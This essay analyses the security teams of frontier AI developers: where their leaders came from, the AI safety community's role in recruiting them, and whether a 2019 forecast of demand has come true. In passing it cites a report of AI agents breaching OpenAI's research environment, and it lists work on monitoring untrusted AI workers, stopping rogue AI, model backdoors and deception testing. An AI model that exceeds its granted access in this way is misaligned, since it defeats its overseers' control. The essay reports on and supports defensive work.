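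Frontier developers may be further along than ordinary employers. According to Anthropic's advert for a senior application security post, the team uses the company's Claude model to look for flaws in code, write fixes and sort flaw reports from outsiders, while people handle what the company calls "the judgment layer". The advert describes the group as "a senior team", as one would expect for a senior post, but Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has described the same change across the company. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Clark explains that it now hires more people with a lot of experience because "returns on intuition" have grown. An experienced person used to need a team to carry out their ideas, and Claude can now do much of that work.

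Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that newcomers learn in a strong industry team and then move to an AI project. This plan works less well if the strongest teams hire fewer beginners, because newcomers will have to start on teams with weaker colleagues and less to protect, and will take longer to make the move.

### Remedies and how soon they would work

The quickest remedy is to recruit experienced security professionals and let them learn about AI, as 80,000 Hours now advises. An engineer who has defended cloud servers for ten years might need a week's course and some reading, while a beginner might need four and a half years. But no course can increase the number of experienced engineers, and many of them will need persuading. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, the security trainer mostly blames the way people explain AI risks, which leaves professionals thinking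 about compliance and their employer's reputation. It would take little effort to try explaining the risks better.

Retraining software engineers for security takes longer but adds to the supply, and moving from another field is a common way into the profession. ISACA (2025), an association for technology auditors and security professionals, found that 46% of respondents drew more than half of their security staff from other fields. Yet only 29% of enterprises trained other employees to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier. A frontier developer is well placed to retrain its infrastructure engineers, because they already know its systems and have earned its trust. They could practise on real servers from the first week, supervised by the existing security team, but they would have less time for product work while they trained.

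Apprenticeships and internships can take people with even less experience. In its hiring survey, ISC2 found that 55% of managers recruited through internships and 46% through apprenticeships. An AI developer that trains an apprentice pays for the supervision, but a rival can hire the apprentice as soon as the training ends. A company that expects this will prefer to hire people others have trained. Large employers that train many people can absorb such losses more easily.

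Companies can also use AI in place of junior staff. This helps immediately, since experienced engineers no longer have to sort alerts or supervise the people who do. But some of the saved time goes on checking the AI, which requires the same judgement that is already scarce. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 63% of professionals said they were spending more time reviewing AI output than a year earlier, and 65% said they were spending more time deciding when to trust its recommendations.

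In the longer term, fewer people acquire that judgement. SANS's chief executive, James Lyne, warned that if too few people learn the basics now, the profession will lack experts later. Cisco recommends having juniors do some basic tasks by hand and then check the AI's work, much as airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. It also cites an experiment in which people who practised writing with AI made less effort but still wrote better afterwards without it. Security analysts may not benefit in the same way, because a writer can see at once how the AI improved a sentence, while an analyst may never learn that the AI dismissed a real intrusion. Professionals disagree about the effect so far, with 37% telling ISC2 that AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% that it had not.

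AI might also learn to do the senior work, which would end the shortage and make a training plan that finishes in 2031 look like a poor use of time. Nobody can confidently predict which security decisions people will still make by then. This uncertainty favours remedies that produce results within a year or two, and it is worst for the beginners whom the early essays and advice encouraged.

### The case for staying in infrastructure

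The mentor who warned effective altruists against an oversupply of security specialists told people already building other IT careers that they didn't need to switch to security. The mentor wrote that experienced engineers who aren't security specialists "make an enormous difference to security" because they know how to build reliable systems that others can protect. An organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a whole security team and no other technologists.

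That comparison is plausible for a 20-person nonprofit but less relevant to a frontier developer, which already employs many engineers and may gain more from another security specialist than from another programmer.

The worry about oversupply is compatible with the reports of a shortage, because a field can have too many newcomers and too few senior people at the same time. Suppose the employers that can teach this work have ten experienced engineers between them, and each can supervise two newcomers. If essays and courses persuade 100 people to retrain, these employers can take 20. The other 80 will have to learn elsewhere or give up, and the employers will be as short of senior people as before. Persuading another 100 would only increase the number of people without a supervisor.

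The mentor's advice fits Chaver's list, which includes people who know AI infrastructure, hardware and systems in depth. An engineer who already runs large computing clusters has one of the scarce skills, and could lose several years of progress by starting again in a job monitoring alerts. They could still move later, since people often change specialisms within IT. On Clinton's timetable, such an engineer could become a security engineer in 18 months.

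## Where AI developers' security leaders and teams came from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hired most of their security chiefs from other technology companies. Nearly all the chiefs were already established in security when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote their essay in 2019. At Anthropic, though, people with ties to the AI safety community did some of the earliest security work, and the Google veteran who became the company's CISO in 2023 had offered training to effective altruists.

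### Ten careers

The table covers six people who have led security at the three developers and four others who worked on Anthropic's security. A tie to the community counts only if the person stated it or publicly took part in the community's work before joining the developer, so speaking at an event after taking the job does not count.

| Person | Post and dates | Earlier employer | Public tie to the AI safety community before joining |
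|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Mann | Part-time on Anthropic's security, 2022 | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Part-time on Anthropic's security, until 2022 | A cryptocurrency company | Gave feedback on the 2019 essay |
| Nova DasSarma | Anthropic systems architect responsible for security, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jason Clinton | Anthropic CISO from 2023, deputy CISO from about late 2025 | Google | Announced a book club for effective altruists |
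| Wim van der Schoot | Anthropic security engineer by 2025 | Unclear | Prompted the book club |
| Vitaly Gudanets | Anthropic CISO from about late 2025 | Netflix | None apparent |
| Matt Knight | OpenAI's first security hire, 2020; CISO from September 2024 to January 2026 | Unclear | None apparent |
| Dane Stuckey | OpenAI CISO from October 2024 | Palantir | None apparent |
| Vijay Bolina | Google DeepMind CISO, December 2019 to August 2025 | Blackhawk Network, Mandiant and others | None apparent |
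| John Flynn | Google DeepMind vice president of security from May 2024 | Amazon | None apparent |

Of the six chiefs, at least five had held senior or specialist security jobs at other companies, and three had worked for Google. Only Clinton had a public tie to the AI safety community. Others may have had private ties, since people rarely explain in public why they took a job.

The table is not a fair sample of security staff, so it doesn't show that three in ten of them came through the community. Companies announce when they appoint a security chief, but ordinary engineers seldom appear in public, and van der Schoot is visible mainly because of the community's own events. Security staff also have professional reasons to keep quiet. In the interview with Karnofsky that 80,000 Hours republished, Wiblin said the podcast had been trying to book security people from AI labs, but they were willing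 to say only so much about their work.

The dates are more informative than the proportions because they suggest that these leaders' careers began before the 2019 essay. Gudanets spent almost 13 years at Google before moving to Netflix in November 2021, according to his speaker profile for the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, so he must have joined Google by about 2009. Flynn managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011, according to Briefly's *CISO Conversations*, an extract from an interview with him. Stuckey joined the data analytics company Palantir in 2014, and Clinton had 11 years of security experience by spring 2023. Bolina became a CISO only six months after the essay appeared, far too soon for a beginner to have retrained.

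The community's push therefore can't have given these people their skills. At most it could have influenced where they used them.

### Anthropic

When Ladish and Heim wrote their 2022 essay, Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time, as Ladish recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Mann was an Anthropic founder who had worked at OpenAI. Ladish had a background in security and had known about the argument for security careers since before Anthropic existed.

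Ladish, one of the two people protecting Anthropic's systems, was also looking for more people to defend AI companies against states, which he called field-building. Someone named Jarrah helped him, presumably Jarrah Bloomfield, who later wrote the 2023 career review. Ladish remembered it as a nervous time because so few people were working on the problem.

DasSarma was responsible for Anthropic's information security in the spring of that year, although Ladish did not count her as a member of the security team. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the person who runs a small company's computer systems may also be in charge of protecting them.

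It is hard to separate Anthropic's early staff from the AI safety community. Fortune (2025) reported that two of its founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI partly because they thought it was becoming too commercial and giving less weight to safety research. But someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 may have done so because of the community, because of a friend at OpenAI or because the job looked interesting. Working there isn't in itself evidence of belonging to that community, so the table lists Mann's and DasSarma's earlier ties as unclear.

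Clinton brought different experience from more than a decade at Google, where he worked on the ChromeOS operating system and the payment service Android Pay before leading security for Chrome's infrastructure, according to IT Revolution's *Jason Clinton*. That last job had prepared him for the state attackers and disloyal insiders that the essays about AI developers warned of. At Anthropic he was responsible for detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT.

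Clinton announced his book club before he moved to Anthropic, perhaps by only a few weeks or months. He may have gone to Anthropic because he shared the community's worries, or because someone he met through the community suggested the job. Anthropic may also have approached him simply because he was a senior Google engineer with experience of state attackers. The public record is consistent with all three.

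*AI Sec Forum People*, AI Security Forum's list of people at its August 2025 event, includes both Clinton and van der Schoot as Anthropic staff. So two people who had organised training for the community in 2023 were working in the same security team two years later. Their acquaintance may well have helped van der Schoot get the job, since employers often hire people they already know. But neither seems to have said so publicly, and van der Schoot may have been a strong candidate anyway.

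Anthropic later appointed Gudanets as CISO and made Clinton his deputy, probably in the second half of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) still described Clinton as the company's top security leader that April, and the forum listed him as CISO for its August event. Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* reported that Gudanets had been Netflix's CISO for nearly four years, which also puts the move in late 2025. No later change in the team's leadership seems to have become public.

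Anthropic was growing fast and may have wanted a security chief who had already run a large department. Clinton had led one team inside Google, while Gudanets had been a vice president of security engineering there and had then overseen security for all of Netflix. Gudanets has no visible tie to the AI safety community, but his deputy does, so Anthropic got both knowledge of the community's concerns and more experience of running a big organisation.

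Anthropic put its chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, another executive from ordinary technology companies, in charge of security. He came from the payments company Stripe and had earlier held senior engineering posts at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle. He also oversees product, computing power and infrastructure. This could help the security team, because he hears about weaknesses and can order engineers to fix them, but it could also hurt, because he is responsible for getting products out.

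The community can also influence Anthropic's security by helping to write policies that raise the standard its security team has to meet. Karnofsky joined the company as a member of its technical staff and worked on its responsible scaling policy, according to Fortune. This policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic must have before it develops or releases more capable models, and Clinton's security organisation had to help meet it. Karnofsky's route into the company is hard to classify, because he was a prominent figure in the community and is also married to Anthropic's president.

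### OpenAI

OpenAI had no dedicated security staff until it hired Matt Knight in 2020, while it was still a small research company preparing to launch GPT-3. He announced his resignation in January 2026, according to Storyboard18 (2026). Storyboard18 doesn't report where he worked before OpenAI.

OpenAI promoted Knight to CISO in September 2024 and hired Stuckey, formerly Palantir's CISO, the following month to share the job, as Maginative's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI* reported. Knight had built OpenAI's defences. Palantir sells data analysis software to governments and companies, so Stuckey had protected a company that states had obvious reasons to attack. He also had experience of digital forensics and incident response in both commercial and government work, according to Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies*.

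Stuckey was apparently left as the only CISO when Knight resigned. No public statement seems to confirm who held the post in late 2026.

By then another executive, Thibault Sottiaux, was leading an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on anonymous sources. One of those sources said that Sottiaux, who oversees product development, had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August.

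A company can make such a transfer in days, whereas a senior security hire often takes more than six months. The engineers already know the systems they are protecting. On Clinton's timetable, they would need about 18 months to become security engineers, but they don't need to become security engineers to build a new access control under a specialist's direction. A transfer on this scale requires an executive with authority over product staff, and a CISO may not have that authority.

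The same report says that some OpenAI employees who did not work in security were worried about theft. Before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, they had already argued to top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

Zabel and Muehlhauser had hoped that recruits who worried about catastrophe would push for caution from inside AI projects. The OpenAI employees did push, whatever their reasons, but Reuters did not identify them or report any ties to the AI safety community. If their account is right, staff warnings did not bring about a large transfer of engineers for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions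 showed the security programme was working.

Commercial rivalry also led OpenAI to hire security staff. The company accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of improperly copying its models by training on their answers. According to a news summary by OODA Loop, someone close to OpenAI's security team said that this had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous" and that the company had been expanding its security staff "aggressively". A developer facing such competition would want more security staff even without warnings about AI catastrophe.

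OpenAI also uses outside researchers to test its defences. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from a security company called Cathedral would work alongside its own teams, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. A developer can bring in such specialists for a short, intensive project without persuading them to leave their jobs, but it still needs staff to fix what they find and watch the systems afterwards.

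### Google DeepMind and other large companies

Google DeepMind hired a CISO earlier than Anthropic did. Bolina held the post from December 2019 to August 2025, according to *Vijay B*, a career profile on The Org. Such profiles are weak evidence for exact dates, but the AI Security Forum's list supports this one by calling him the former CISO at the time of its August 2025 event.

Bolina had previously worked for the payments company Blackhawk Network, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and Mandiant, a security firm known for investigating break-ins by states. He built DeepMind's AI security and privacy team. He appeared at the forum as he was leaving DeepMind or afterwards, so his appearance is not evidence of how he got the job.

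Flynn became DeepMind's vice president of security in May 2024, more than a year before Bolina left. He had previously been CISO at Uber, worked at Amazon, and been director of information security at Facebook. He is the most recent head of security with a clear public record, though it doesn't show whether he still held the post in late 2026.

Flynn told SecurityWeek that he was a "very technical" kind of CISO with an engineering background. He agreed that a security leader should be a hacker at heart, if a hacker is someone who loves to explore and test the limits of new technology. He thought the combination helped him reconcile limiting risk with what developers wanted to do. This outlook is close to the security mindset that alignment writers admired, but Flynn had developed it while working for about two decades at companies with enormous systems to protect.

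DeepMind's own security chiefs are responsible for only part of its protection, because its parent company, Google, has a much larger security organisation. Royal Hansen, Google's vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that his team builds the basic technology that keeps billions of people safe online (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). An engineer on that team may do more to protect a DeepMind model than someone who works at DeepMind.

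Anthropic and OpenAI began as small companies and had to build their security teams from nothing, so one or two early recruits could make up the whole team. DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014 and could draw on Google's existing security staff. A community that wanted to place a few committed people in AI security could therefore make a visible difference much more easily at Anthropic than at DeepMind.

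Like Google, Meta and Microsoft protected huge online services long before they trained large language models, so the career of a company-wide security chief reveals little about who guards the models. There seems to be no comparable public account of who built xAI's security team.

### Ordinary team members

Job adverts show the kind of people developers wanted below the top level. When Gudanets arrived, Anthropic was looking for specialists in incident response, cloud security architecture, and the security of containers and virtual machines, according to The Stack. Containers and virtual machines let many programs share a computer while keeping them apart. Engineers usually learn to secure them by working for a cloud provider or a company with many cloud servers, so asking for this skill favours applicants from ordinary technology companies.

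Google DeepMind wanted people who could combine several kinds of security work. Its advert for a *Strategy & Operations Lead, Global Security* in Mountain View, California, describes a team that handles both physical and information security. The team decides which new protections to introduce, manages serious incidents, and works with other Google teams and outside specialists. A later advert, for a *Strategy & Operations Senior Manager, Security & Risk Operations*, asks for a "seasoned security and risk leader" to advise senior managers and run security programmes in areas such as robotics.

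The later advert describes the recruit as the team's first member based in the United States, which would be wrong if the company had filled the Mountain View post with someone who stayed. DeepMind may have failed to fill the earlier vacancy, changed the job, or advertised the same opening twice, but adverts rarely show whether a company hired anyone.

Talks and course pages provide a few more names. Keri Warr, the Anthropic security engineer who mentors MATS fellows, has a connection with AI safety training, and so does van der Schoot. But employees may form such connections after they are hired. A person could join Anthropic from a bank, hear colleagues worry about catastrophic risk and start mentoring a year later. Counting community members on the security team would then overstate how many people the community had recruited.

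OpenAI required a senior insider risk investigator to hold a security clearance. Many experienced investigators with a clearance will have worked for an intelligence agency, the police, the armed forces or a government contractor, which suggests that AI developers also recruit from these employers. This fits Constantin's report of hiring from the intelligence services.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, AsiaOne reported. It also reported that he had kept in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. Investigating an allegation like this requires someone who knows how foreign governments approach employees, and people who have spent their careers securing web browsers get little practice in that.

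### Reasons people gave for joining

A few security professionals have explained why they joined an AI developer. When Stuckey moved to OpenAI, he wrote that security was "germane to OpenAI's mission". He wanted to protect hundreds of millions of users, help democratic institutions benefit from the technology and support the development of safe AGI (quoted in SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*). Gudanets wrote that he would protect Anthropic's research and help make sure AI development "happens safely and responsibly".

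Both statements mention safety, but they can't establish a tie to the AI safety community. Senior employees wrote them to announce that they were joining companies that describe their own missions in similar words, and almost anyone taking these jobs could have written the same. The statements could reflect deep concern about catastrophe or ordinary enthusiasm for a prestigious job.

Clint Gibler gave a more personal explanation when he joined OpenAI in June 2026. He writes tl;dr sec, a newsletter for security professionals, and had long argued for designing software so that entire types of flaw cannot occur. He wrote that being at OpenAI made this goal feel achievable in a way it never had before, and that he hoped to "work for the security industry, at OpenAI". He thought security professionals could make the whole world noticeably more secure within a few years.

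Gibler wanted to benefit the public, but he explained this by pointing to software flaws everywhere and didn't mention stolen weights or uncontrolled AI. Schneier similarly advised people to enter security because of today's insecure devices. Developers can evidently attract people who want to do good without recruiting them through the AI safety community.

His explanation also raises a problem with counting "security" recruits, because some security specialists at AI developers use models to help other people fix software. Knight, for instance, spent part of his last years at OpenAI leading the research and product development that produced Aardvark, which uses AI to strengthen software defences. This work may prevent a great deal of harm, but it does not directly stop anyone from stealing OpenAI's models. A career history therefore needs to describe what the person did, not just name the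 employer and label the job "security".

### Recruitment routes compared

The next table groups the same people and some others by how they came to security work at a developer. Clinton appears twice because he belongs to two groups. Knight and DasSarma are missing because it is unclear where they worked before.

| Route | Security leaders | Other staff and advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and security companies | Clinton, Gudanets, Stuckey, Bolina, Flynn | Probably most engineers, given the experience that adverts ask for |
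| Government | None directly, though Stuckey had held government roles | Investigators and former intelligence staff; Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's board |
| AI safety community | Clinton | Ladish, van der Schoot; Karnofsky in a related policy job |
| Transfers within the developer | Sottiaux, for OpenAI's 2026 initiative | Mann; OpenAI's production engineers |

Technology companies supplied the leaders because they are among the few employers where someone can learn to run a large security department. Some also provide experience with state attackers, which Clinton gained on the Chrome team and Mandiant's investigators gained by studying break-ins at their clients. Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended training at a company like Google for this reason. Their advice about where to learn looks sound, but the leaders had started working at such companies long before the essay recommended it.

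Government has more visibly given AI developers prestige and specialist knowledge than heads of security. Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A director can question the company's defences against states and insist on answers, but doesn't run the security team. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, to advise on using AI to strengthen national security and cybersecurity. His job concerns what OpenAI's technology can do for governments and allies, rather than the company's own defences.

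Security staff at AI developers also advise governments. Bolina joined a cyber advisory board at Britain's Cabinet Office in March 2025, while still at DeepMind. An appointment like this lets governments and companies learn from each other, as Ladish wanted, without anyone changing careers.

The clearest examples of people coming to security work through the AI safety community are from when Anthropic was small. In 2022 the company could offer little of what a senior Google engineer might expect, such as a large team or an established reputation, but people who already worried about AI had a stronger reason to help. Supplying such people may have been the community's most useful contribution to staffing, because somebody had to protect the company before it could attract a CISO from Netflix. Without them, Anthropic might have paid a contractor or given the work to another of its engineers.

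Clinton is the hardest of the six security chiefs to classify. He is the only one who might count as a community recruit rather than just a Google recruit, but he had already spent 11 years learning security elsewhere. A commenter on the 2019 essay had proposed interesting established security experts in catastrophic risk instead of relying on worried newcomers to become experts, and Clinton's career fits that alternative. Nobody seems to have recorded whether someone in the community persuaded him to care about catastrophic risk or he was already concerned about it.

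## Counts of people and the 2019 forecast of demand

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser made a numerical forecast of demand for security experts, so later headcounts can test part of their case. The forecast covered jobs, not who would fill them, so it could come true even if developers hired every member of their security teams from Google and Netflix. Estimating how many people the AI safety community added requires a separate calculation.

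### The forecast and its wording

Zabel and Muehlhauser made three estimates of the demand for experienced security experts in roles focused on reducing global catastrophic risk.

| Year | Estimated demand | How sure they were |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 3 to 15 people, mostly for AI | "Probably" |
| 2029 | More than 25 | More likely than not |
| 2029 | More than 75 | At least "plausible", if advanced AI projects grew and cyberattacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated |

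The forecast's ten-year period ends in June 2029, so scoring it in December 2026 is two and a half years early. To pass 25, the number would have to rise by about two thirds from the top of the 2019 range, or more than eightfold from the bottom.

The forecast's wording limits how much credit it deserves if it proves correct. Zabel and Muehlhauser's "more likely than not" covers every probability from just over 50% to near certainty. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If demand passes 25, a forecast of 51% scores 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01. "Plausible" is even vaguer, since almost any result would be consistent with it.

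In the comments, either Zabel or Muehlhauser predicted that there would probably be fewer of these jobs than similarly valuable jobs in AI policy. The same commenter thought the community might still not meet the need, even if many suitable people tried, because few people worried about catastrophic risk and few of those would suit security work.

### Anthropic's team from 2022 onwards

The best public headcount for a frontier developer's security team comes from Ladish's February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said Anthropic's team had grown from two part-timers in 2022 to "a few dozen" people and was due to double soon. If a few dozen means 36, the team added about 34 people in roughly one to two years, or between one and three a month. Doubling would have brought it to 72.

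Ladish no longer worked there and described these remarks as his understanding from outside. He knew the people involved, so he is unlikely to have been far off about the team's size, but the doubling was only a plan when he spoke.

It is also unclear whom he counted. Clinton's responsibilities at Anthropic went beyond engineering to compliance, physical security and IT, according to Foresight Institute's profile of him. If he counted people in all these areas, the few dozen might include staff who manage laptops or door passes, who are not the kind of experts Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind.

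The growth weakens the claim that developers couldn't hire, since any shortage did not stop a well-funded developer from building a substantial team quickly. Karnofsky called the search for security staff a nightmare in 2023, when Anthropic was building most of this team. But a company can hire 34 people and still lack the two or three it most needs, and Ladish gave no figure for vacancies.

Ladish listed the team's growth as a sign of progress, along with RAND's research, the gathering at DEF CON and Clinton's book club. He also said that many more people were approaching him and 80,000 Hours about the field. He did not say that any of this interest had led to the hires at Anthropic, which could have had other causes, such as the company's larger budget and the arrival of a well-connected Google engineer as CISO.

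Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to further growth but doesn't give a total. The Stack reported that Anthropic was "hiring widely across security" when Gudanets became CISO. Revelio Labs counted 33 openings for insider-threat specialists at Anthropic in 2026, nearly as many as the whole team of early 2024, though openings are not employees. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, and it is unclear whether to count them as security staff. Leaving them out would miss most of the extra work, but including them would mean that the security team grew enormously within weeks.

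### Chaver's count of the field

Chaver's estimate covers a field rather than a company. It describes the field in the winter of 2025–26, since the post uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025, and was online by 14 February 2026. Chaver is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving and so has plenty of contact with the organisations involved, but may more easily overlook people outside the funder's network.

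For each problem, Chaver listed the organisations working on it and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. The table gives the six problems on the "shortlist" that Chaver wanted more people to work on.

| Problem | Examples of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights and algorithms | Putting SL5 into practice, rules on developers' security | 30–40 |
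| Protecting models from tampering | Filtering training data, planning for sabotage | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use a model | Identity checks, safeguards built into chips | 2–10 |
| Verifying how computing power is used | Checks on training runs in data centres | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers nobody fully trusts | Detailed permissions, monitoring inside developers | 5–15 |
| Detecting and stopping rogue AI | Sandboxes, network monitoring, response plans | 1–5 |

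The rows add up to between 88 and 150 people, with a midpoint of 119. That fits Chaver's estimate of about 120 people, which Chaver thought was equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. This would mean that each person spent, on average, between a third and a half of a full-time job on the work. The total also includes people who "have worked" on these problems, so some may have moved on.

Chaver warned that the count probably missed independent and unpublished research. Most of what a developer's security team does is unpublished, so the largest gap is probably inside the companies. The total supports this guess, because Chaver found only 30 to 40 people anywhere working to prevent the theft of weights and algorithms, about the size of Anthropic's entire security team two years earlier. Either most of that team worked on other things, or the count left out many of its members.

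The method also requires deciding how much involvement makes someone a contributor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that was collaborating with more than 50 participants on a standard for SL5, which exceeds the top of Chaver's range for theft. But those participants included data centre operators, chip suppliers and decision-makers at AI developers. Chaver might reasonably have left out a participant such as a manager who commented on two drafts.

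The count also includes people who are not security experts. The row on theft, for example, includes people who work on regulation. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a more detailed follow-up on the same problems, describes experience with AI training or research on hidden backdoors as useful for protecting models from tampering. Much of that work comes from academic machine learning, whereas the 2019 forecast concerned people with substantial security experience.

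Chaver's choice of problems affects the count most. The same survey estimated 150 to 200 people securing critical infrastructure, 120 to 150 securing code written by AI and another 150 to 200 working on things like watermarks for AI-generated media. Adding those three groups to the shortlist would raise the total to about 500 to 700. Chaver left them off because they already had more money, people and attention. That is a sound reason for deciding where to send the next recruit, but the people in those groups may still be reducing catastrophic risk.

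### How the score depends on which jobs count

A count of employees understates demand, because employers also want people they have not yet found. Whether the forecast is correct still depends on which roles count as "focused" on catastrophic risk.

| Jobs counted | Size | More than 25? | More than 75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job in frontier developers' own security teams | A few dozen at Anthropic alone in early 2024 | Almost certainly | Very probably |
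| Everyone who has contributed to Chaver's shortlist | About 120 people | Yes | Yes |
| The same work, measured in full-time jobs | 40–60 | Yes | No |
| Full-time work on theft of weights and algorithms, from Chaver's count | Perhaps 10–20 | No | No |

The last row assumes that people working on theft spent a third to half of their time on it, like everyone else on the shortlist. The figure is probably too low, because security engineers at developers likely work on it full time and Chaver may have missed many of them.

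The broadest definition, by contrast, counts too many people. Google had a large security organisation in 2019, and some of its staff protected systems that DeepMind relied on. If all those staff had counted, demand would already have been far above 15 when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote, and their forecast would have made no sense. The first row therefore includes DeepMind's own security staff but not the rest of Google's.

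Job descriptions do little to distinguish security work for AI safety from ordinary corporate security. OpenAI's listing for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes security as foundational to the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and includes preparation for "future transformative technologies" among the team's principles. The team's stated task is to protect the company's technology, people and products. The same work would catch a spy copying model weights and an employee selling next year's product plans, so its focus depends on which threats the company prioritizes.

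Zabel and Muehlhauser clearly intended to count jobs at AI developers, since they wrote about security teams at leading AI projects and their condition for passing 75 was that those projects would grow and suffer worse attacks. But they told a commenter that the key roles were for people who could think through unusual threats and design defences to match. That description includes an engineer who plans how to keep out a foreign intelligence agency, but probably not a colleague who prepares documents for an auditor.

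If a third of Anthropic's 36-person team does work of the first kind, Anthropic has 12 such jobs, and three developers with similar teams would have 36 in total. Smaller organisations add a few more. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, was recruiting for an internal security team in September 2026, according to the EA Forum. On this reading, demand has very probably passed 25, well ahead of time. It is uncertain whether demand has passed 75, because nobody has published how many security staff at each developer work on the threats Zabel and Muehlhauser described.

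The condition for the higher number has been at least partly met. AI developers have grown enormously, and states and criminals have more reason to attack them. Public reports of attacks have also become more common, but victims often keep quiet, so these reports are a poor guide to whether attacks "intensified sharply".

It is also hard to decide which outside researchers to count. By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed more than a thousand applications for its security grants and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The projects covered subjects such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. These grants show demand for AI security expertise, but a project that stops a chatbot from leaking someone's emails may have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

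The forecast was reasonable, and the lower number now looks too cautious. That supports the 2019 claim that a field of work would appear. It is much weaker support for the claim that the AI safety community had to supply the workers, because growing demand also attracts people from outside that community.

### Fewer people for the same work

Counts of people are becoming a worse measure of how much security work developers want done, because AI systems now do some of it. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, though people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

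The amount of code to check has also grown. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that its Claude model writes about 80% of the code the company adopts. If 36 people had reviewed all the old code by hand, reviewing today's code as carefully would take 288. Anthropic has Claude do much of the reviewing instead.

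In 2029, developers might want much more security but still employ fewer than 75 people of the kind Zabel and Muehlhauser described, in which case the forecast would have been right about the threat but wrong about the number of jobs. The reverse is also possible, because each new AI agent with access to a company's systems creates more work for the people who design permissions.

### An illustrative calculation of the community's share

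To estimate how many extra people the community's efforts gave a security team, multiply three numbers:

*extra hires = team size × share recruited through the community × chance that the developer would not otherwise have made an equally good hire*

If 20% of a 36-person team came through the community, that is 7.2 people. If there was a 30% chance in each case that the company would otherwise have found nobody as good, the community added about 2.2 people. The table shows the result for other values.

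| Share recruited through the community | 10% chance of no equal hire | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Only the team size has a source, and it is an exact number standing in for Ladish's "few dozen". The percentages are illustrations, not based on any survey or hiring record, and were chosen to cover a range that neither a sceptic nor an enthusiast would find absurd. The table is useful for showing how much the answers vary, with the largest fifteen times the smallest before rounding.

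The largest figure is probably too high, even if each of its inputs is possible, because the two percentages tend to move in opposite directions. If "recruited through the community" includes anyone who had read an essay or been to a conference, the share might reach 30%, but many of those people would have applied anyway, and the company would have lost nothing without the essay or conference. If the phrase covers only people who would never otherwise have considered the job, the chance that the company would not have found an equal hire may be higher, but far fewer people qualify.

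The estimate of extra hires also shouldn't double when the team doubles, because the community's share of the team was probably largest when Anthropic was small and may have fallen since. If four of the first 36 members came through the community and none of the next 36 did, the share falls from 11% to 6% while the number of extra hires stays the same.

### Records that would narrow the range

Developers already hold most of the data, since their recruitment systems often record whether an applicant came from a job board, a recruiter or an employee referral. Matching those records with 80,000 Hours' list of people it advised would give a better estimate of the share than looking for familiar names at public events.

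A developer could also ask its security staff, in confidence, how they first heard of the job and what they would otherwise have done. Most of them would need to answer. If 20 of 36 people reply and four say they came through the community, the true share could be anything from 11%, if none of the 16 who didn't reply came that way, to 56%, if all of them did.

Hiring managers can judge better than recruits the chance that nobody equally good would have been hired instead, since they know who the runner-up was and how long the post had been empty. Suppose eight people on the team came through the community, and managers report that they had no acceptable alternative to two of them. The chance is then at least 25%, and somewhat higher if some of the other runners-up were clearly worse. Managers should answer soon after each hire, before they know how well the recruit turned out.

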